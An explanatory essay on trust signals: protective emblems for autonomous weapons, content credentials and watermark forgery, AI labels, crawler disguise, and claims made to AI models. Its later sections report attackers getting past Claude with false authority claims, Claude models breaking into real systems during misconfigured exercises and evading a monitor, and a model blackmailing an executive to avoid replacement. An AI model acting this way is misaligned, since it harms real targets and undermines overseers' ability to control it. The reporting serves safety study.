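MinAI is a proposed system that can call off an attack but not start one. In a demonstration, a standard image-recognition program found red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Two Australian companies also tried it on people surrendering. It picked out a man in civilian clothes with a white flag, another with his hands behind his head, and two people with their hands up and a rifle lying apart from them. A later version might follow the whole sequence of a soldier holding a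 gun, dropping it and raising his hands.

These examples show that the program can recognise the signs, but not how often it would miss them in smoke or at night. Even a low error rate could undermine trust in the software. Suppose it recognises 95% of ambulances and mistakes only 2% of military trucks for ambulances. If it sees 20 ambulances and 1,000 military trucks, it will stop 19 attacks on ambulances and 20 on trucks. A commander who learned that about half of the stops were mistakes might well turn the software off, despite the 19 ambulances it had saved.

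Deliberate deception could make the errors much worse. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. An image classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Someone might similarly alter a red cross so that people still recognised it but a drone failed to detect it, or make a drone detect a cross where people saw only a dirty tarpaulin. Devitt and colleagues recommend protecting the training data from tampering, but that would not stop anyone from altering the cross itself. They also suggest extending the law on perfidy to cover people who trick such systems into calling off strikes.

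### Whiteflag

Devitt and colleagues propose combining image recognition with Whiteflag, a free messaging system for people on all sides of a war. Timo Schless, one of these colleagues, helped develop Whiteflag. A hospital could use it to announce its location, and soldiers could use it to surrender by radio beacon or text message. Whiteflag records messages on a blockchain, a shared database that is hard to alter afterwards, so an army could not plausibly claim that a warning had never existed.

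Developers had tested Whiteflag to level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning that it worked and seemed useful but still needed trials under realistic conditions.

The blockchain can prove who sent a message and when, but not that the message is true. A soldier can text an offer to surrender and still keep his rifle. Devitt and colleagues therefore propose comparing messages with other reports and giving more weight to agreement between unrelated sources. For example, a claim that a clinic is full of fighters is better supported by an aid worker, a satellite image and a local resident than by ten soldiers from one battalion, who may all be repeating the same rumour.

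Whiteflag also lets a hospital encrypt its location so that only trusted parties can read it. This might have appealed to the Syrian doctors who feared that bombers were using the UN's list. But the air force that most needs to know the location may be the one the hospital trusts least.

### When a machine should doubt the signal

If a weapon always spares anything that transmits a protective signal, combatants have a reason to cheat. Internet Explorer kept accepting false privacy policies however common they became, and a missile with an equally rigid rule would keep sparing ammunition trucks with stolen transmitters. But a weapon that disregards the signal whenever cheating seems common will sometimes attack a real hospital because other people cheated.

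Holding back should usually be less risky for a drone's operators than for the infantryman at the farmhouse. He may die if he trusts a false white flag, whereas they may lose only a drone or the chance to hit a truck. His restraint threshold in the earlier model was 10%. Theirs should be 50% if they think sparing a cheat is no worse than attacking a real hospital. The difference in risk shrinks if the truck they spare is carrying rockets that will kill people an hour later.

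The law also favours obeying the signal. An attacker must normally give a hospital a warning and time to comply, which a missile seconds from impact cannot do. A weapon should therefore stop for a valid signal unless a person with evidence about that particular site has already decided, after any required warning, that an attack is lawful. It should never treat the absence of a signal as permission to attack, because many medics and most civilians have none.

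This rule would still reward cheats unless somebody caught them later. Weapons could report every attack they broke off, so that people could investigate the site and revoke a false signal. If jamming had cut its radio link, a drone that returns to base could still deliver its report there, but one built to explode on its target may never deliver one.

Little is publicly known about how weapons now in use would respond to a protective signal. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that there is no agreed test for calling a weapon fully autonomous. The most commonly cited definition, from the US Defense Department, covers systems that can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

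In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no infantry present. People were steering those machines remotely, so the operators could recognise the surrender and hold fire. Ukraine has also used drones that steer themselves for the last few hundred metres after an operator has picked the target, because jamming often cuts the radio link near the front. If a soldier raises his hands in those last seconds, the operator may be unable to stop the drone, which would then have to detect the surrender itself.

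## Labels on AI-made content and identities for AI agents

ADEM can prove who vouched for a hospital's server, but not whether an army is running something on it. Labels that mark a picture as coming from a camera or an AI system have the same limit, as do the names AI agents give when they visit a website. Some labels give people reason to trust a picture ("a camera took this") and others give them reason to be cautious ("AI made this"), so a liar may gain by forging a label or removing one.

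### Signed credentials and hidden watermarks

*Content credentials* follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Suppose someone takes a photo with a camera that supports them:

1. The camera writes a list of statements about the photo, such as when and with what device it was taken.
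2. It computes a digital fingerprint of the photo and signs this and the statements with a secret key.
3. It attaches the signed statements to the file, with a certificate showing that the key belongs to an approved product.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature, recomputes the fingerprint, and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's list of trusted issuers.

According to C2PA's *FAQs*, those issuers may give certificates only to products that have passed its conformance programme. C2PA also says that faking credentials is infeasible because it would require breaking modern cryptography. But a valid signature shows only which key signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since. As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out, a signature does not certify that the statements are true.

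Anyone can remove the credentials by taking a screenshot. A watermark hidden in the picture itself is harder to remove. Google's SynthID usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression, according to the company's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Some other watermarks start in the random noise that many image generators gradually turn into a picture. The company running the generator can choose noise that follows a secret pattern, and its detector later runs the process backwards to look for that pattern.

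The company that adds a watermark usually controls the checking too. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But Lead Stories (2026) found that Google's chatbot Gemini recognises only marks from Google's tools, and that people have to use a separate OpenAI website to check for OpenAI's. A picture with no mark may come from another company's AI. No one can recall a watermark from copies already in circulation.

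Even a robust watermark is of little use if checks for it are unreliable. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored photo that made an arrested activist appear to be crying, and it did not dispute the doctoring. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about the picture, the first response was that Google's AI had altered it. When the journalists asked again, the response was that the photo was authentic.

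### The camera that signed a flying pug

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photos with content credentials. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would let it sign a picture it had not taken. He later got it to put a genuine signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, without breaking any cryptography.

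Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Their credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance", it wrote in an email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Honest photographers therefore lost the proof attached to their genuine pictures. But a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing new pictures as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

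The revocation also had little effect on viewers, because the usual checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless someone changed their settings. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's tool still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. Only software that checked for the revocation could detect it, whereas any submarine captain could see that the Kiowa's red crosses had gone after the British repainted it.

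C2PA made this check optional out of concern for privacy. Its supporters also rely on timestamps from a trusted third party. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a timestamp can show that a signature was made before its certificate was revoked, so the signature can remain valid. This makes sense if someone steals a key on a known date. It does not help with the Nikon flaw, because Horshack's camera signed the pug image while its certificate was still valid. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker could replace a timestamp without the tools detecting it.

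The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They found that a picture from an Arizona government trial passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. C2PA describes its requirements for products as stringent, but the researchers say that certification relies largely on manufacturers' own reports, as TRUSTe's seal did.

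C2PA has fixed some of these problems. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted several of the researchers' suggestions, and the conformance programme now sets security levels for signing certificates, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). So a viewer could learn that a picture came from a device with weak protection. Golaszewski and colleagues still advise against relying on credentials for journalism or legal evidence. That seems right when the credential is the only evidence, though forging one takes much more skill than writing a false caption.

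### Marks removed and marks forged

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, released in the autumn of 2025, put a visible logo on its videos. 404 Media reported that tools for removing the logo spread within days. Roboin Blog (2025) described other tools that added the logo to ordinary videos and warned that people could use them to pass off genuine footage as fake. A forged logo could also mislead chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, did not test real videos with a forged logo, but when it asked three chatbots about Sora videos, they cited the logo in most tests as evidence that the videos were AI-made.

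Forging a hidden watermark is harder, but researchers have done it in several ways. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only one watermarked image and no knowledge of how the watermark works. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that requires no expertise in forgery and can transfer a watermark from one image to another, including a real photo.

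These experiments do not show that anyone can forge SynthID. A developer has claimed to be able to strip it from AI images and insert it into ordinary photos, but Google disputes this, according to AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*.

A forged watermark can make a company look responsible for a picture its AI never made. It can also increase what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. *Reject and Report* (2026) argues that a detector should therefore reject forgeries and alert the watermark's owner to them. The paper found no existing defence that reliably did both, and proposes a watermark designed to do so. These alerts would also give the owner some idea of how common forgery is, which nobody currently knows.

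### Real pictures dismissed as AI

There seems to be no well-documented case of someone forging a hidden watermark onto real war footage to discredit it. People who want to discredit footage have had easier methods, such as citing a mistaken result from an AI detector. During the 2026 Iran war, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to refute rumours that a missile had killed him. X users replied with a result from the AI detector Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was real. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, suggest that a filter blurring the background misled the detector.

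In another case, Tech Policy Press reported that people used coloured "heatmaps" that looked like forensic analysis to discredit authentic images of a strike on 1 March. In some of the cases it documented, the heatmaps may have been invented outright.

People can also be misled by an accurate label. In March 2026, a photo of an American pilot, whom Kuwait had apparently shot down by mistake, was found to contain a SynthID watermark. AFP's fact-checkers (Al-Monitor, 2026) found a blurry earlier version with no sign of AI, along with a video and satellite images that supported the account of the event. Someone had probably used Google's AI to sharpen a real photo. The watermark correctly indicated that Google's AI had been used on the picture, but anyone who took it to mean that the event was invented was wrong, just as people were wrong to think a padlock meant a website was honest.

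Platforms also mislabel content without anyone deceiving them. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, someone altered a photo to make his bodyguards appear to smile. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) reports Meta's admission that its systems also applied the altered photo's fact-check to the real one.

Detectors look for traces of AI in pictures, whether or not the pictures carry a mark. They can wrongly flag genuine photos or miss AI-made ones, and reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Blachez and colleagues tested five detectors on 15 genuine photos related to the Iran war, and 10 of the 75 results (13%) wrongly identified a photo as AI-generated. ScamAI made six of the ten errors. Sightengine made no mistakes with the genuine photos but caught only five of 15 versions that the testers had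 drastically altered with AI. AI or Not caught all 15 and misjudged one genuine photo. The sample is too small to rank the tools reliably, but with a 13% error rate, anyone who wants to deny a real photo has a fair chance of finding a detector that labels it AI-generated.

### What labels do to belief

Even accurate labels can mislead. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made true claims. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and in the last group a third of the posts had the wrong labelling. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

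| Image and claim | Effect of labels on correct judgments |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | More correct |
| AI image, true claim | Fewer correct |
| Human-made image, false claim | Fewer correct |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear difference |

People seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. But the label only indicates how the picture was made, and a false claim can appear with a real photo just as accurate news can appear with an AI illustration.

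These effects were small. When a false claim came with an AI image, people correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. A measure of how well people told true claims from false ones fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Someone equally inclined to answer "true" or "false" would go from answering about 59% of questions correctly to 58%. The researchers also wrote new captions for the posts that paired AI images with true claims, because they could not find enough real ones.

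Earlier studies of fact-check warnings found a similar *implied truth effect*, in which items without a warning gain credibility because others have one. According to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. The review also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers distrusted profiles they thought AI had written, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles.

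When some AI-made pictures are labelled, it can be reasonable to trust unlabelled ones more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made. If none are labelled, a viewer should give each picture a 20% chance of being AI-made. If honest companies label 180 of the AI-made pictures, only 20 of the remaining 820 are AI-made, or 2.4%. But people who want to deceive are the least likely to keep the label, so those 20 will probably include the most harmful fakes, and viewers will be less wary of them.

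Labels may also affect how people rate a text more than what they conclude from it. In a British experiment with a representative sample, labelling an article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had few wider effects (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). In an American experiment, 1,601 people read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025).

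Wrong labels could eventually lead people to distrust AI labels in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held discussion groups with 18 people, some of whom said they would stop trusting AI labels after even occasional mistakes, though people often mispredict their own behaviour. Most participants worried more about unlabelled AI images than about real photos labelled as AI.

### What European law requires

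Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reported. The main duties differ between companies that provide AI systems and those that use them:

- Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or other AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Routine editing aids are exempt.
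- Businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made or altered them. They must do the same for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date. That date appears to be the end of a grace period for the machine-readable marks of generators already on the market in August.

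National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A voluntary code of practice gives more detailed guidance. Under its drafts, providers would combine signed credentials with a hidden watermark, because either can fail alone, and offer a free way to check for their marks.

The EU AI Act imposes fines for missing labels. Article 50 also requires providers' marks to be as reliable as is technically feasible, so careless marking may break the rules too. But it does not expressly forbid outsiders from putting an AI mark on a genuine photo, though laws on fraud or defamation may apply. The law of war takes roughly the opposite approach, since it lets a hospital leave the red cross off its roof but forbids anyone from displaying a false one. European legislators were mainly worried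 about undisclosed AI content, but a false AI label on footage of a real atrocity could do as much harm as unlabeled footage of a fake one.

### A file that asks crawlers to stay out

Website owners also want to know who or what is visiting their sites, because many visitors are now programs. Some of these are crawlers, which collect web pages automatically. In a plain text file called *robots.txt*, a site's owner can list which pages each crawler may visit. A newspaper might admit Google's search crawler but refuse the one that gathers training data for OpenAI. Like Do Not Track, the file is only a request. The crawler's operator decides whether to obey it, and the system does not check for compliance.

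Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, found in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7% of leading sites refused AI crawlers by name, another 27.2% refused all bots, and only 1.8% explicitly welcomed AI crawlers. A site owner who refuses all bots has refused AI bots too. An AI company could still argue that these owners never thought about AI, but that argument is weaker than the advertisers' argument that a browser's default setting was not a user's choice.

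TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, estimates how often crawlers disobey robots.txt. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier rate. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, according to Digiday. For the first half of 2026, TollBit reported that about 15% of AI page fetchers on European sites had reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. That figure covers different sites and only one kind of bot, so it does not show an improvement. TollBit also benefits commercially when publishers are alarmed, and it can count only the bots it recognises.

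Some of these companies deny that they are breaking the rule. When a ChatGPT user asks a question, a program may fetch a page to answer it. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to such visits because a person started them. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed a statement that this program obeyed the file. Perplexity, an AI search company, takes the same position on these visits, and Google says in its documentation that its similar programs generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all of its bots obey it.

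The companies have a point, since the user could have opened the page in an ordinary browser. But a site's owner may depend on visitors who see its advertisements, and an owner who refuses one of these programs by name has made their wishes clear. Fernandez (2026) reports in *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt* that some agents still entered about half of the sites whose owners had refused them by name.

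### Names that any program can give

To refuse a crawler, a site must recognise it. Each program that requests a page sends a short text, the *user agent*, that gives its name. Anyone can write "Googlebot" there, and many site owners will let in a program with that name because they want to appear in Google's search results. In the earlier model, Googlebot is the coral snake and the impostor is the kingsnake.

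Site owners can catch this kind of impostor by checking its internet address against the list Google publishes for its crawlers. A program calling from any other address is not Googlebot, and Google can withdraw an address by removing it from the list. But such lists change, some operators do not publish one, and an agent running on a shared cloud service may have the same address as thousands of unrelated programs.

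An agent can also pose as a person by controlling an ordinary browser and routing its requests through home internet connections. Honest agents often use ordinary browsers too, because they have to click buttons and fill in forms. Traffic from agents that use browsers this way grew by 7,851% in a year, according to figures from the security company HUMAN in Fortune (2026).

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for millions of sites, accused Perplexity of this kind of disguise. Its engineers had set up new websites that no search engine listed, closed them to all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers contained details from the pages. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, a program identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac visited instead, using changing IP addresses. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler stopped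 after reading robots.txt. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity replied that fetching a page for a user is not crawling, and that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed millions of requests to it. It said that most of them came from other customers of BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud, and that Perplexity used the service only occasionally.

The test is good evidence that Perplexity's system obtained pages whose owner had closed them to bots. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happened, because Cloudflare had to infer who was behind the disguised traffic. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking AI crawlers and charging them for access, so it gains when publishers distrust the crawlers. Neither Cloudflare nor Perplexity could easily prove its claims about the millions of requests, because the programs that sent them carried no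 identification that outsiders could check.

### Signed names for agents

*Web Bot Auth* replaces an agent's self-declared name with a signature. Cloudflare's engineers helped design the system, and an IETF group is working to standardise it. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key on its website. When the agent requests a page from another site, it signs the request with the matching secret key and includes the address of the public key so that the site can check the signature. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so an eavesdropper who copies it cannot use it on a different site or after it expires. OpenAI already signs requests from ChatGPT's agent this way.

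Anyone with a web address can create such an identity without an authority's approval. Each site checks identities itself or leaves that to a company such as Cloudflare. If someone steals a key, the operator can remove it from its own website, but sites that have saved a copy may accept it for a while. Nobody can revoke a dishonest operator's identity everywhere. Individual sites can block the operator, who can then register a new address for a few dollars.

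A signature is therefore most useful for building a reputation. If a signed shopping agent overloads a site or ignores its rules, the site's owner can tell which operator is responsible and refuse its agents without refusing all others. With signatures, Perplexity could also have shown which requests were its own, but it could not have proved that it sent no unsigned ones.

An agent can hide by leaving out the signature and pretending to be a person. If most honest agents sign, the unsigned traffic will consist of people and agents posing as people, and website owners may respond by asking unsigned visitors to log in or solve puzzles. These checks would burden honest people too, as Kabul's patients were burdened when police began to search every ambulance. Large companies that check signatures for many sites would also gain influence over which agents can use the web, and a small operator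 whom one of them wrongly distrusts might have nowhere to appeal.

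## Claims addressed to AI models

A website can use a signature to identify the company running an AI agent. The agent's model also has to judge whether people's claims are true, often without other evidence. Anyone can lie with almost no effort by typing "I have permission to test this system" or "this is only an exercise".

### Attackers who claim to be defenders

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign against about thirty companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. They also split the work into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which broke into a few of its targets.

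The lie was plausible because real security firms make similar requests. They study malicious software and look for weaknesses in their clients' systems, so a defender can ask exactly the same question as an attacker.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models treat honest defenders, using 2,390 requests that student teams had made while defending computer networks in an American college competition. Three models from 2024 either refused or gave only vague help in response to 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 21.8% when students mentioned their authority, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% when they did not.

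Students may have mentioned their authority mainly when a request was already sensitive. To test this, the researchers reworded requests to remove the claims, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they reworded only the requests that the models had refused, as their description suggests, some would have succeeded on a second try even with the claims left in. The overall rates also imply that only about 6% of the requests contained such a claim.

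Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. The claim may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or the models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers. Only the second would mean that misuse had eroded credibility, and the study cannot separate the two. No one has shown that the 2025 espionage campaign made models refuse honest defenders more often.

Distrusting these claims can still make sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 honest people and 50 attackers ask for the same sensitive help. If 10% of the honest people and 80% of the attackers claim authority, 95 claims are true and 40 are false. About 30% of those who claim authority are then attackers, compared with 1.2% of those who don't. As with the TRUSTe seal, a sign meant to reassure becomes a reason for suspicion if dishonest people are more likely to use it.

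Many refusals come instead from classifiers, separate programs that AI companies use to block dangerous subjects. Anthropic knew that its biology classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, would block many legitimate users, but considered the possible harm from misuse too great. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The danger of these subjects would probably justify some blocking even if nobody had ever lied about being a researcher, but companies could make exceptions if they could tell who was honest.

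### Checking who is asking

OpenAI started a verified-access programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find weaknesses in "my code" could come from someone who wants either to fix them or to exploit them. In April the company announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026.

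| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access, open to organisations and individuals |
| Authorised attacks, to test security | Daybreak Red, with stronger checks | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users |
| Attacks to test critical systems such as power grids | No separate level | Specialized Access, with up to 25 users, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
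| Checks on individuals | Government ID and a physical security key | Government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
| Losing access | Possible if account security lapses, after which the user must verify again | Possible at Anthropic's discretion if it sees a breach of its policies |

The physical key makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account and exploit the trust its owner has earned. Anthropic also requires most members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. In the earlier calculation about cheating, keeping this data raises the chance of detection, and a verified user has more to lose than an anonymous one.

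The programmes still rely partly on applicants' word. An in-house team applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access must show evidence of its work, but it only has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A real security professional could lie about that. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are not expected to prevent all misuse.

Honest people can also fail the checks. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot explain or overturn a failed verification. After an error in its verification process, the company removed some users' access and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

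Both companies warn that approved users may still have requests refused, but neither states in its terms how often. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives the nearest figure, reporting that a model reserved for Daybreak Red completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests. OpenAI reported that result itself, and it does not cover the honest people whom the programme turns away.

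### A test that was connected to the internet

People also tell models what environment they are running in. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions wrongly said that the models had no internet access. Someone had misconfigured the exercises, but nobody had meant to deceive the models.

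Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new software. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter that company's database.

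Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks mainly to the faulty set-up, since the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. By September the company thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Outsiders face a similar problem when an army shells a hospital and then says it doubted that the red cross was genuine.

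Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for other evidence of how Mythos 5 had interpreted its surroundings. They showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it reasoned that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with this evidence, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A blunt message that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

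These results suggest a failure of compliance as well as credibility, because the model expressed more doubt without showing more restraint. The evidence is limited because an edited replay cannot exactly reproduce the original exercise. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was knowingly dishonest.

The model's mistaken reasoning also misled another AI system when Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. The false claim that nothing was real would have made the monitor far less likely to flag the actions, even though nobody had written it for that purpose.

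Anthropic could not find a definite cause. It suspects that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of its training exercises are simulations. But a faulty set-up cannot explain every such case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a test where it had deliberately been given access.

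### When "test" and "real" may both be false

Developers often deceive models in the other direction. To learn whether a model would steal or sabotage given the chance, they invent a company, fill it with fake emails and present it as real. Models sometimes notice the deception. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best model did much better than chance but worse than the human comparison group. That year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests.

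Models can also make the opposite mistake. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, described a Google model that often mistook ordinary use for a test and dismissed true information, such as the current date, as made up.

Suspecting that a situation is fake can change a model's behaviour in either direction. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the chance to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. But in a simulated version of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model wrote in its reasoning that at least part of the situation was fake.

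A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its targets aren't real may behave worse. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The models in the simulated version were right that the situation was fake, so their behaviour there may not predict what they would do to a real company.

The restraint threshold described earlier shows how sure a model should be before it acts. If attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as failing an exercise, the model should stop when the chance that its target is real is more than about 0.1%. When researchers interrupted a replay to ask Mythos 5 to estimate this chance, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was carrying on, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less, though even 1% is ten times the threshold.

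The simplest safe rule is for a model to treat its surroundings as real unless it has very strong evidence that they are not. But a model that followed this rule strictly might also refuse to attack the dummy targets that testers use to find out how dangerous it could be. Testers would need a credible way to tell the model when a target is fake, and attackers would then try to copy that method.

### Reserving a marker for the truth

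The researcher Lukas Finnveden proposed such a marker in August 2025, mainly to let people make deals with AI systems. A developer might offer a model computing time for its own use if it admits its goals differ from the developer's. The model would have good reason to suspect a trick, because developers control what it sees and often put it in invented situations.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden suggests that a company choose a piece of text, which he calls an *honesty string*, and never lie to a model in a conversation that contains it. If models trusted the string, a developer could pay them to reveal dangerous goals or to show their full abilities in a test. Finnveden also thinks that if AI systems' interests matter, some ways of deceiving them may be morally wrong. He suggests that companies avoid staging fake deals even without the string, and that they compensate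 models that harm their own interests by helping.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the idea into rules for an imaginary company. The company would enclose each statement it vouches for in a pair of tags. Only a few administrators could use the tags, and a compliance officer would review every known use and publish a quarterly report. Because the company would rarely use the tags, their absence would not make a statement suspect.

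The tags would not have to be secret, because the company would filter them out of users' messages. Publishing them could help, because later models would be trained on text describing the policy. But someone might get the tags past the filter, use a close imitation, or get a model to treat some other phrase as the real marker. A company that lets people download its models cannot filter what they type. A digital signature like ADEM's would be harder to forge, but Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check one without outside software, and the developer could fake that software's output.

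Because genuine uses would be rare, most tagged messages could be false even with a very good filter. Suppose a company uses its tags 20 times a year and outsiders try to use them a million times. If the filter stops 99.99% of those attempts, 100 get through, and 83% of the tagged messages that reach models are false. To keep the false share below 5%, the filter could let through only one of the million attempts.

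A model usually does not remember other conversations, so it would not learn from experience that people were abusing the tags. Later models could learn it from their training data, and Forethought's draft forbids the company to remove evidence of violations. A single scandal might therefore reduce trust in the tags for several generations of models. This prediction rests on an analogy with flags and emblems, since neither Finnveden nor Forethought reports testing a marker on a model. The closest evidence Finnveden discusses is an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its disagreement with its training. The researchers kept their main promises, but Claude's instructions still contained false statements about how Anthropic trained it.

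The main objection is that developers need to deceive models to test them. Finnveden replies that they could still use nearly all their invented scenarios without the string. But a model might behave dangerously only when it sees the string, and nobody would have tested for that. Both proposals therefore allow developers to put lies beside the marker when a model must withstand every kind of input, if they train or tell that model not to trust the marker. For each model, a developer would have to choose between testing it on every kind of input and being able to make it a credible promise. That seems a reasonable trade-off if only a few models ever need such promises.

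A reader of *Being honest with AIs* on LessWrong raised a different problem: people want an enforceable contract, not just good faith, when the stakes are high. No court would enforce a company's promise to its own model, so the model would have to rely mostly on the company's reputation.

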